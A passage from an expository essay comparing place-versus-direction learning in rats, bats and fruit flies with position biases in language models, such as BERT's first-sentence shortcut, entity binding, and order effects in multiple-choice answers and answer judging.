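In a later experiment, summarised in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard injected rats with the neurotransmitter glutamate after early training sessions. Rats injected in the hippocampus were still going to the place on day 16, while those injected in the caudate nucleus were already making the habitual turn on day 8.

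The shift doesn't always appear. *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum* (2018) tested 12 rats on the same two days and found equal proportions of place and turn learners both times, although eight rats switched strategy between tests. If every rat had chosen at random on each test, about six would have switched, and eight or more would have switched about 19% of the time. A rat's choice on a single test may therefore be weak evidence of a lasting strategy.

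### A place or a direction?

The experiments of Tolman and colleagues and of Packard and McGaugh share a flaw. If the food is always in the east arm, a rat can find it from either start by going to that place or by heading east at the junction. Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews pointed this out in 1949. Moving the maze within the room separates the two strategies.

Suppose a rat starts from the south and learns to turn right into the east arm. The experimenter then moves the maze east until the end of its west arm is where the end of the east arm was. The table shows where each strategy would take the rat after this move, after a change of starting point, and after both.

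| Change | Same turn | Same direction | Same place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the maze east | East arm | East arm | West arm |
| Start from the north | West arm | East arm | East arm |
| Both | West arm | East arm | West arm |

Packard and McGaugh changed only the starting point, so their "place learners" could have been heading in a fixed direction. The experiment still shows that the hippocampus and caudate nucleus support different strategies, but it doesn't show that the hippocampal strategy is to go to a particular place.

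When Blodgett and colleagues trained rats in a maze that was moved between two positions, the rats that could rely only on place made more errors than any other group. Those with a constant direction to follow made the fewest. Skinner and colleagues found much the same in 2003, when most of their place group never reached the criterion of 18 correct trials out of 20.

The experimenters suspected that the rats hadn't noticed the maze moving, since the views from the two positions were so similar. So they rotated the maze between trials instead of shifting it sideways, which gave the rats a different view from each start. Rats then learned the place as quickly as other rats learned a turn or a direction. The earlier failures therefore don't show that rats cannot remember places, because a rat also has to know where it is starting from to use a remembered place.

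Whyte ran similar tests in water, where rats had to swim to a hidden platform. She trained 33 rats to make the same turn every time and tested them after 16 and 64 trials. They followed a direction or repeated the turn more often than they went to the original place. In her second experiment, rats again struggled to learn a place when the maze shifted sideways but succeeded when it rotated.

### Moving the pool

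For years, the Morris water task was the standard evidence that rats remember places. A rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. The platform stays in the same place across trials, but the rat starts from different points. After training, rats swim fairly directly to the platform. If the experimenter removes it, they search the quarter of the pool where it used to be.

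But the pool doesn't move either. If $c$ is the position of its centre in the room and $p_{\text{pool}}$ is the offset from the centre to the platform, then

$$p_{\text{room}} = c + p_{\text{pool}}.$$

As long as $c$ stays the same, a memory of $p_{\text{room}}$ and a memory of $p_{\text{pool}}$ lead to the same spot, so training can't favour one over the other. In 2007, Hamilton, Akers and colleagues distinguished between the two by training rats from several starting points, then removing the platform and moving the whole pool.

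Suppose, using made-up distances, that the platform was 40 centimetres east of the pool's centre and the pool moves 80 centimetres east. The platform's old position in the room is now 40 centimetres west of the pool's centre. Its old position in the pool is still 40 centimetres east of the centre, at a point in the room where the rat has never found a platform.

The rats went to the old position in the pool. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that rats use distant objects in the room to choose a direction and the pool wall to judge how far to swim. In *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task* (2008), Hamilton, Akers and colleagues then looked for conditions that would make rats prefer the position in the room. Whyte reports that transparent walls produced this preference, but that a follow-up study found that it was short-lived.

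*The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* offers another explanation, in which the rat does remember a place but locates it relative to the pool's wall. Because the pool is round, the wall looks the same from every side, so the rat needs the room's landmarks to tell east from west.

I find this more convincing than a purely directional strategy, because the rats were trained from several starting points. In a pool 180 centimetres across with the platform 40 centimetres east of the centre, a rat at the western edge has to swim due east and a rat at the southern edge about 66 degrees north of east, so no single direction works from both. A rat could learn a separate direction for each start, but it would still have to recognise where in the pool it was. Starting the rat from an unfamiliar point in the moved pool could test this. A rat that had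 only learned a direction for each start would have none for the new point, whereas a rat that knew the platform's position in the pool could still swim straight to it.

Recordings from the hippocampus fit the boundary explanation. Place cells are neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In studies that Whyte reviews, experimenters moved the apparatus by 33 to 120 centimetres, and most place cells kept firing at the same spot on the apparatus instead of the same spot in the room. When they rotated the distant landmarks, the firing locations rotated as well. The rat's map seems to take its origin from the apparatus and its orientation from the room. Both reference frames are allocentric, so calling a code "allocentric" doesn't specify which part of the world it is fixed to.

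Rats can use the room's frame if they have to. Adults learn to swim to a fixed position in the room when training separates that position from the pool's position and the experimenters hide the pool's boundary, for example by filling the pool to the brim. Young rats swim in the right direction from about 20 days old but go to the right place in the room only from about 26 days, which suggests that the two abilities are distinct.

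### Cells that signal the goal

A place cell signals the animal's current location, not its destination. Sarel and colleagues looked for a signal of the destination by recording from the hippocampus of bats as they flew along winding paths to a landing place (*Vectorial Representation of Spatial Goals in the Hippocampus of Bats*, 2017). They found neurons whose firing depended on the angle between the bat's heading and the goal. Many of these neurons responded this way even when a barrier hid the goal, so the bats must have been relying on memory and not only on sight.

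This angle is an egocentric bearing. The bat could compute it by subtracting its heading from a remembered direction in the room, or it could keep an egocentric estimate up to date as it flies. The firing alone doesn't distinguish these two possibilities.

Other neurons in the bat hippocampus each fire at a certain distance from the goal, and more of them are active close to it. *Hippocampal and Retrosplenial Goal Distance Coding After Long-term Consolidation* notes this in discussing similar signals in brain scans of people. The distance to the goal is the same in every frame, so these cells can't show which frame the goal is encoded in. When the bat flies at a constant speed, they could instead be signalling time to arrival. For example, a bat flying at 4 metres per second is 2 metres from landing when it has half a second left to fly.

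*Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O'Keefe, 2022) found a code in rats that combines frames. The rats repeatedly chose between platforms in a honeycomb maze. Some routes were indirect, so the rats often couldn't move straight towards the goal. At each choice point, Ormond and O'Keefe measured how a place cell's firing varied with the direction the rat was facing.

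For many cells, the directions of strongest firing pointed towards a single spot, which the researchers call a convergence sink. Suppose a cell's sink is at (7,6). When the rat is at (2,3), the cell fires most when the rat faces about 31 degrees north of east. At (7,1), it fires most when the rat faces north, and at (9,6), when the rat faces west. A compass cell would fire most for the same direction wherever the rat was. The convergence-sink cell's strongest firing therefore indicates that the sink is straight ahead, which is an egocentric relation to a point fixed on the map.

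Individual sinks were spread all over the maze, but their distribution was centred near the goal, and the directions for the whole population converged on it. When the researchers changed the goal, the sinks moved towards the new one, which rules out a code tied only to fixed landmarks. The shift doesn't show whether the cells follow the goal because the rat is trying to get there or because it expects a reward there, since the two normally coincide.

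Some hippocampal cells are tied to reward locations more directly. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment on a virtual track with the reward either at the end or in the middle. Ordinary place cells fired at the same point on the track in both cases, while a separate group fired at the same position relative to the reward. The hippocampus can therefore represent the same journey relative to both the track and the reward.

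### The place the rat is about to visit

When a rat goes to the wrong place for a reward, its brain activity can help show whether the brain is representing the rat's destination or the reward's location. Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while rats travelled between reward sites. The activity indicated where the rat would go next. It appeared before the rat set off, persisted throughout the journey, and didn't depend on the rat seeing or smelling the destination. When the rat went to the wrong site, the activity already indicated that site at the start of the trial.

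The neurons' activity therefore did not just reflect the true location of the reward. The signal stayed the same while the rat's position changed, so it was not a displacement or bearing from the rat either. Basu and colleagues strengthened the case by showing that briefly disrupting the activity at the start of a journey led to navigational errors.

This leaves open whether the code contains coordinates. It might only label the sites, without specifying how they are arranged. The recordings also do not show whether a rat that heads for the wrong site has a wrong goal or a wrong belief.

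### Recent recordings

*Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (2025), which separated egocentric from allocentric signals, is the closest equivalent here to moving the cheese. A rat had to enter an unmarked zone of an open arena to make food appear at a random spot elsewhere, so the goal was a place with no object in it. The experimenters then rotated or duplicated a prominent landmark without moving the zone.

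The rats kept going to the correct zone, so their behaviour followed the room's frame. But activity in the postrhinal cortex, where neurons encode positions relative to the rat's body, shifted to match the landmark. Activity in the medial entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring parasubiculum, which use an allocentric code, stayed tied to the room. None of these areas devoted extra activity to the goal zone, so their neurons may supply the map on which other neurons mark the goal.

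Several times a second, place cells in the hippocampus fire in a rapid sequence, or sweep, that runs from the animal's current position to places ahead of it. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (2026) examines whether these sweeps sample the paths the animal might take or point to places of interest on an allocentric map, whatever the animal's heading. According to the title, they indicate the goal's direction. A sweep along an open path to the goal would fit both explanations, so the best evidence for a map would be sweeps towards a goal that the animal was neither facing nor able to reach directly.

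The other study, *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (2026), trained rats to use a particular frame. The rats discovered which of six sand-filled wells contained food and had to find it again 90 minutes later. Some training required an allocentric strategy, with the rats starting from different boxes, and some required an egocentric strategy. The study reports that the strategy determined how the hippocampus represented space. If so, an allocentric code found in an experiment may partly reflect what the task required, and we should be cautious about describing any one frame as the hippocampus's own.

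### How a fly turns towards its goal

In the fruit fly, researchers have identified the cells that convert an allocentric goal into an egocentric command. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a circuit that compares the fly's heading with the direction in which it is trying to go, both measured relative to the world. Neurons called EPG cells track the heading, and others called FC2 cells signal the goal direction. When the researchers activated chosen FC2 cells, walking flies turned towards the corresponding direction, much as activating one cell in channel 55 sends the maze mouse to a chosen square.

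A third group, the PFL3 cells, receives both signals and compares them. Some PFL3 cells promote left turns and others right turns. According to *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*, the two sets receive copies of the heading signal that are shifted in opposite directions, so one set in effect detects when the goal is to the left and the other when it is to the right.

A simplified model shows how this produces a steering command. Let $h$ be the heading and $g$ the goal direction, both measured anticlockwise from east, and let $\alpha$ be the size of the shift. Suppose that each set has $N$ cells with evenly spaced preferred directions $\theta_i$, and that each cell adds its two inputs and squares the result. The total activity of the left-turn cells is then

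$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\cos(h+\alpha-\theta_i) + \cos(g-\theta_i)\bigr]^2 = N\bigl[1+\cos(g-h-\alpha)\bigr].$$

This is greatest when the goal is $\alpha$ degrees to the fly's left. The right-turn cells have the opposite shift, so their activity is $R = N[1+\cos(g-h+\alpha)]$. The difference between them is

$$L - R = 2N\sin\alpha\,\sin(g-h).$$

The steering command is therefore proportional to sin(goal direction − heading). A positive value turns the fly left, and a negative value turns it right. Without the squaring, the cells would only add their inputs, and both totals would be zero whatever the fly's heading. Real PFL3 cells don't compute an exact square, but they need some nonlinear response to compare the two angles.

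Suppose the goal is due north, at 90 degrees, and the fly is heading 60 degrees, so the goal is 30 degrees to its left. With a shift of 90 degrees, the left-turn activity per cell is 1.5 and the right-turn activity is 0.5, so the fly turns left. If the goal were at 200 degrees and the heading at 170, both activities would be the same. The turn command depends only on where the goal lies relative to the fly's body, even though both inputs are measured relative to the world.

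The sine rule works poorly when the goal is behind the fly. At 150 degrees to the left, the difference is the same as at 30 degrees, and at 180 degrees it is zero. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, found that another group of cells, PFL2, helps by making the fly turn faster. These cells are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. In the same simplified model, with a shift of 180 degrees, their activity per cell is $1-\cos(g-h)$.

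| Goal's position | Left-turn cells | Right-turn cells | Difference | PFL2 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight ahead | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° to the left | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 90° to the left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 150° to the left | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.87 |
| Directly behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A fly facing directly away from its goal gets no signal to turn left or right, but it can't hold that heading for long. Any slight turn produces a left-right difference in the signal, which turns the fly further in the same direction until it faces the goal.

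The size of the shift is a little uncertain. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, a map of the connections between these neurons, gives about 90 degrees for PFL3 cells and 180 for PFL2 cells. Westeinde and colleagues describe the three sets of cells as about 120 degrees apart, which would put the PFL3 shifts nearer 60 degrees. In the formula above, using 60 degrees instead of 90 changes only the strength of the command, since $\sin 60^\circ$ is 0.87 and $\sin 90^\circ$ is 1. Models also differ in whether the command sets the speed of the turn, as in *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, or the probability of turning each way, as in some others.

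The goal in this circuit is a direction, as in a directional proxy, not a place. To reach a place, the fly would have to update the goal angle as it moved. The circuit could steer equally well by an updated angle, so its existence doesn't show whether flies remember places.

The fly's turns reveal even less about the frame of its goal, because the circuit's output merges with other signals. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) studied DNa02, a neuron that carries steering commands out of the brain. DNa02 receives direct input from PFL3 cells, and it also receives signals that steer the fly in response to smells and temperature. The same DNa02 activity could therefore turn the fly left either towards a remembered compass direction or in response to an odour.

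## Do language models use position as a shortcut?

Language models sometimes look for an answer where answers usually appear, instead of working out which part of the text answers the question. Position in the text corresponds to location in the maze, and the content the question asks for corresponds to the cheese. Older question-answering models learned this shortcut easily. Large models tested in 2026 are much less sensitive to position, but some still strongly favor certain positions, especially when they judge which of two answers is better.

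### Answers in the first sentence

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) created the closest equivalent of the fixed-corner maze in *Look at the First Sentence*. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, which a model answers by marking the first and last words of the answer. From its 87,599 training questions, they kept only the 28,263 with an answer in the first sentence. The answer was then always in the same part of the passage, just as the coin was always at the end of the level in CoinRun.

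The table gives F1 scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how much the marked words overlap with the correct ones. BERT and XLNet were widely used language models at the time.

| Model and training | Answer in first sentence | Answer in later sentence | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, all training questions | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| BERT, first-sentence answers only | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
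| The same, with randomised word positions | 80.7 | 34.6 | 50.5 |
| The same, with the best remedy | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| XLNet, first-sentence answers only | 87.2 | 16.8 | 45.3 |

After training only on examples with the answer in the first sentence, BERT mostly marked words in the first sentence, wherever the answer was. The smaller training set doesn't explain the drop, because BERT scored 85.1 overall after training on a random sample of the same size.

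Shuffling the sentences of the training passages raised the overall score to 81.9. More surprisingly, cutting every training passage down to its first sentence raised it to 81.2, although the answer was still at the beginning. Training on full passages may teach the model to reject words after the first sentence, because all of them are wrong answers. Shortened passages can't teach this because they don't contain those words.

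The shortcut also weakened when the training answers came from later in the passage. BERT scored 43.1 after training on second-sentence answers and 58.0 after training on fourth-sentence answers, even though the fourth-sentence set had half as many examples. The fourth sentence begins at a different word position in each passage, so word position is a less precise cue, much as the corner was a less reliable cue when the cheese region was larger.

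For their remedy, Ko and colleagues combined the model's probabilities with a fixed guess based on position alone. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to word $i$, training used

$$\hat p_i \propto p_i\,e^{g\,b_i},$$

where $b_i$ is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is a weight. The guess already favours the first sentence, so the network gains little from learning the same preference and has to learn which words answer the question. At test time, the guess is left out and only $p_i$ counts.

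The overall score depends heavily on the size of $g$. With $g$ fixed at 1, which multiplies the odds of first-sentence words by about 2.7, the score was 42.2. When the model learned $g$ for each passage, $g$ averaged 7.42, which multiplies the odds by about 1,700, and the score was 81.6. The method requires the designer to know which shortcut to expect, unlike the regret-based methods for choosing mazes.

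### Two frames for a sequence

Attention in a transformer compares the contents of words in pairs. Without position encodings, which mark where each word is, BERT would treat a passage as an unordered collection of words.

BERT uses absolute position encodings, which give each word a vector for its index, counted from the start of the text. This is an allocentric frame with its origin at the first word. XLNet uses relative encodings, which give the offset from one word to another, like a world-aligned displacement in the maze. Text has no equivalent of the agent's heading, so the offset doesn't need to be rotated.

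Rotary encodings, which the LLaMA and Pythia models use, show how an offset can replace an index. They rotate the query vector $q$ of the word at position $i$ and the key vector $k$ of the word at position $j$ by angles proportional to their positions. The attention score is then

$$(R_{i\theta}\,q)^\top (R_{j\theta}\,k) = q^\top R_{(j-i)\theta}\,k,$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $\theta$ a fixed angle. Only the difference $j-i$ remains.

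A model with absolute position encodings can directly learn that the answer is among the first 30 words, while one with relative encodings can learn that the answer comes soon after some other word. But if the text has a landmark at a fixed place, such as a marker at its edge, a model with relative encodings can still work out a word's absolute position from its distance to that landmark, much as a convolutional network can use zero padding. Relative encodings may therefore make the first-sentence shortcut harder to learn, but not impossible. XLNet did only slightly better than BERT on later answers, and the two models differ in more than their position encodings.

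Randomising the absolute positions helped more, but Ko and colleagues used a fairly mild form of randomisation. They drew 384 numbers from 1 to 512 and assigned them to the words in ascending order. The thirtieth word then gets a number near 40, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the number still indicates that the word is near the beginning.

### Finding one fact among several

Models can also track position in units larger than words. Suppose a model reads a list of what several people love and then has to say what Joe loves. To answer, it has to keep each person paired with the right thing, which researchers call binding.

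*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that LLaMA and Pythia models mark both members of a pair with a matching tag, a vector added to their activations. In a task that paired two people with two countries, exchanging the countries' tags cut accuracy from about 99% to 3% or less. Exchanging the people's tags as well restored it to at least 97%. But exchanging the encoded positions of the two people hardly changed the answers, so the model was using the tags rather than the words' positions to match people with countries.

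Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, showed that the tag itself depends on order. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents. As they pushed the activation of the first box further along a single direction, the model named the contents of the second box, then the third, and so on, with some skips and repeats. The two findings are compatible if the model assigns tags by order as it reads, because changing a word's encoded position afterwards would then leave its tag intact.

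Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether order is enough in longer lists, with up to 20 groups of items. They compared three ways of finding an item: by its group's position in the list, by the name in the question (the lexical mechanism), or by a pointer to the answer itself (the reflexive mechanism). Ordinarily all three lead to the same answer, so they needed something like a distinguishing level. They built pairs of texts such as these:

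| Text | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source of the copied activations | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on both prompts and copied the activations at the last word of the second prompt into the first. If those activations encode "the second group", the model should answer "jam". If they encode "whatever goes with Ann", it should answer "ale". If they encode pie directly, it should answer "pie". If the copying has no effect, it should still answer "tea".

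Position largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of a list of 20 groups. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers from a small Gemma model, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because these models, including GPT-OSS-20B, process text from beginning to end. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it can't mark the name with "tea". It instead stores a pointer back to "Tim" at "tea", and uses that pointer to answer "Who loves tea?"

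A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an answer, "cod", that was not in the original text. Copying the activations no longer made the model give the copied answer, as expected if they held a pointer, since the text had no "cod" to point to. Copying the activations from one layer later did make the model answer "cod", so by that layer they contained the answer itself.

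They combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\bigl(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\bigr) + w_{\text{lex}}(i_L)\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}(i_R)\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms indicate. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ varies with position in the list, while the other two terms each favour a single group. The formula's predicted probabilities scored 0.95 for similarity to the small Gemma model's, where 1 means identical. A version that used only position, and treated it as exact, scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). Without the positional term, the full formula scored about 0.67.

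The 0.95 is therefore not the share of answers that the formula predicts correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also averaged the model's probabilities over many texts before the comparison, and these averages are easier to predict than a single answer.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) showed that a model can be redirected to another fact, much as the maze mouse can be redirected to another square. Zhou took lists of four facts and averaged the change in activations when the question switched from one fact to another. Adding this average change to the model's activations on a new list, with new names and contents, produced the intended fact's answer in 84.1% of cases in a Qwen model, 53.9% in a Gemma model and 36.2% in a Llama model. Random changes of equal size almost never produced that answer.

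The reference frame is the order of facts in the text, rather than the order of words or names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In texts like this, the activations after a question about Carol were closer to the usual pattern for a second fact than for a third at least 96% of the time in all three models.

Zhou concludes that models find facts by order of mention rather than by name, which seems to contradict the lexical mechanism. But the main tests used only four facts, and position works best in short lists. Zhou also found that in lists of up to eight facts, the codes for later facts are closer together, which fits the blurring that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed.

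Language models may also use a relative code. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models keep separate representations for the current item and the previous one, though the tested models made only limited use of the previous-item representation.

In all of this retrieval by order, the model selects the target by content and uses position only to encode where it is. To find that Joe is in the second group, it must first match the name in the question to the text. This is therefore not a shortcut like the one in the first-sentence experiment, where BERT selected the target by position.

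### Multiple choice

In multiple-choice tests, researchers can move the right answer without changing the question. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options produced accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer at A in every question of a standard English test, then at B, then C, then D. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions. None of these runs used the models' extended "thinking" modes.

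| Model | Answers directly | Answers directly, after five examples | Asked to reason step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models and step-by-step reasoning mostly reduced the gap. But GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even when it reasoned. With 1,425 questions per position, chance would produce a gap of about two points.

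A small gap can also mean that the test is too easy. A model that answers nearly every question correctly makes few errors that could reveal a position bias. *Bits or permutations?* cites a finding that this bias is detectable only in models with a base accuracy between about 60% and 95%.

It is unclear whether the preference is for a place in the list or for a letter. A preference for the first option would resemble a location proxy more than a preference for "A" would, since the latter would be more like a habit of pressing one button. Li and colleagues always listed the options from A to D, so their results can't separate the two. *GYROval* (2026) calls the question disputed and cites one study that found the letter mattered more and another in which 43 models favoured "A" even with the options in random order.

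### Judging and long texts

Developers often use language models to decide which of two answers is better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gave each pair of answers to the judge models in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. The researchers had predicted that three judges with thinking architectures would all stay below 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did not.

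This makes me doubt Li and colleagues' conclusion that thinking models are "nearly immune" to position bias. They tested thinking modes only in DeepSeek models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, and only on questions with a correct answer. Judging may be harder because the two answers can be almost equally good. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that judges' position bias is greatest when the answers are close in quality. Judges would then be using position to break ties, whereas BERT relied on position despite clear evidence about the answer.

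Position preferences also vary between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which swapping the order changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 cases and was much more balanced. GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, so the same model can evidently prefer different positions in different tasks.

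A language model judge can show position bias even when it sees one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges scoring against a rubric tend to choose scores at particular places in the list of options. A few random reorderings of the options reduced the resulting error for most models.

The best-known position effect in long texts is "lost in the middle", in which models use information at the beginning or end better than information in between. Li and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle. In their own tests with 20 documents, the largest gap between positions in any of four languages was 2.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.2 points, in Arabic, for DeepSeek-V4. They used only 500 questions per position in each language, so chance could explain much of the smaller gaps.

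Position bias may also be harder to notice in ordinary use. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that position matters little in practical document retrieval, because both relevant and misleading passages benefit from being at the beginning or end.

These studies don't include the newest models available in October 2026. For the large models they do cover, the evidence suggests that position effects are small in English questions with a definite answer, and larger in some other languages and in close judgements.

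### Where the comparison with the maze fails

The mouse can pass the cheese on its way to the corner, and its route shows that it can still navigate. A question-answering model is given the whole text and produces an answer, so there is no route to examine. GPT-OSS-20B is more like the mouse, because it had to choose a series of moves in its text grids.

The shortcut is also a way of finding information, not a goal. A model that reads the wrong document may still be trying to answer the question, so its mistake is more like a wrong belief about where the cheese is. BERT is a borderline case because its output is a position in the text. Ko and colleagues expected models that write out their answers to be less affected by the shortcut, but did not test this.

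Third, the mouse learned to seek the corner because the cheese was always there, but *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that transformers that process text from left to right favour its beginning and end before any training.

A toy version shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two layers, and in each layer every word takes the plain average of itself and all the words before it. In a text of $n$ words, the weight of word $j$ in the final word's output is

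$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}.$$

With 100 words, this is 5.2% for the first word and 0.7% for the fiftieth, because the first word contributes to every later average. The last word gets only 0.01% from averaging, but real transformers also carry each word's own activations forward directly, which gives the last word a strong influence on the output. Words in the middle have neither this direct influence nor the first word's large share of the averages.

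*Lost in the Middle at Birth* calls the resulting curve inevitable, and reports that the dip in the middle became relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps of a small Qwen model. But the curve measures each word's influence on the output, not the model's accuracy, and 100 steps is a tiny part of training. The small gaps in GPT-5.2's results suggest that a finished model can largely overcome the dip.

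Other researchers' explanations emphasise how trained models distribute their attention. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) lists several, including "attention sinks", which are initial words that receive a lot of attention even when they carry little meaning.

The remedy for a position bias depends on its cause. Shuffling the sentences removed most of BERT's bias toward the first sentence, because that bias came from a correlation in the training data. If a bias comes from the architecture, removing the correlation may not be enough. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* proposes training models on texts where the important information is in the middle.
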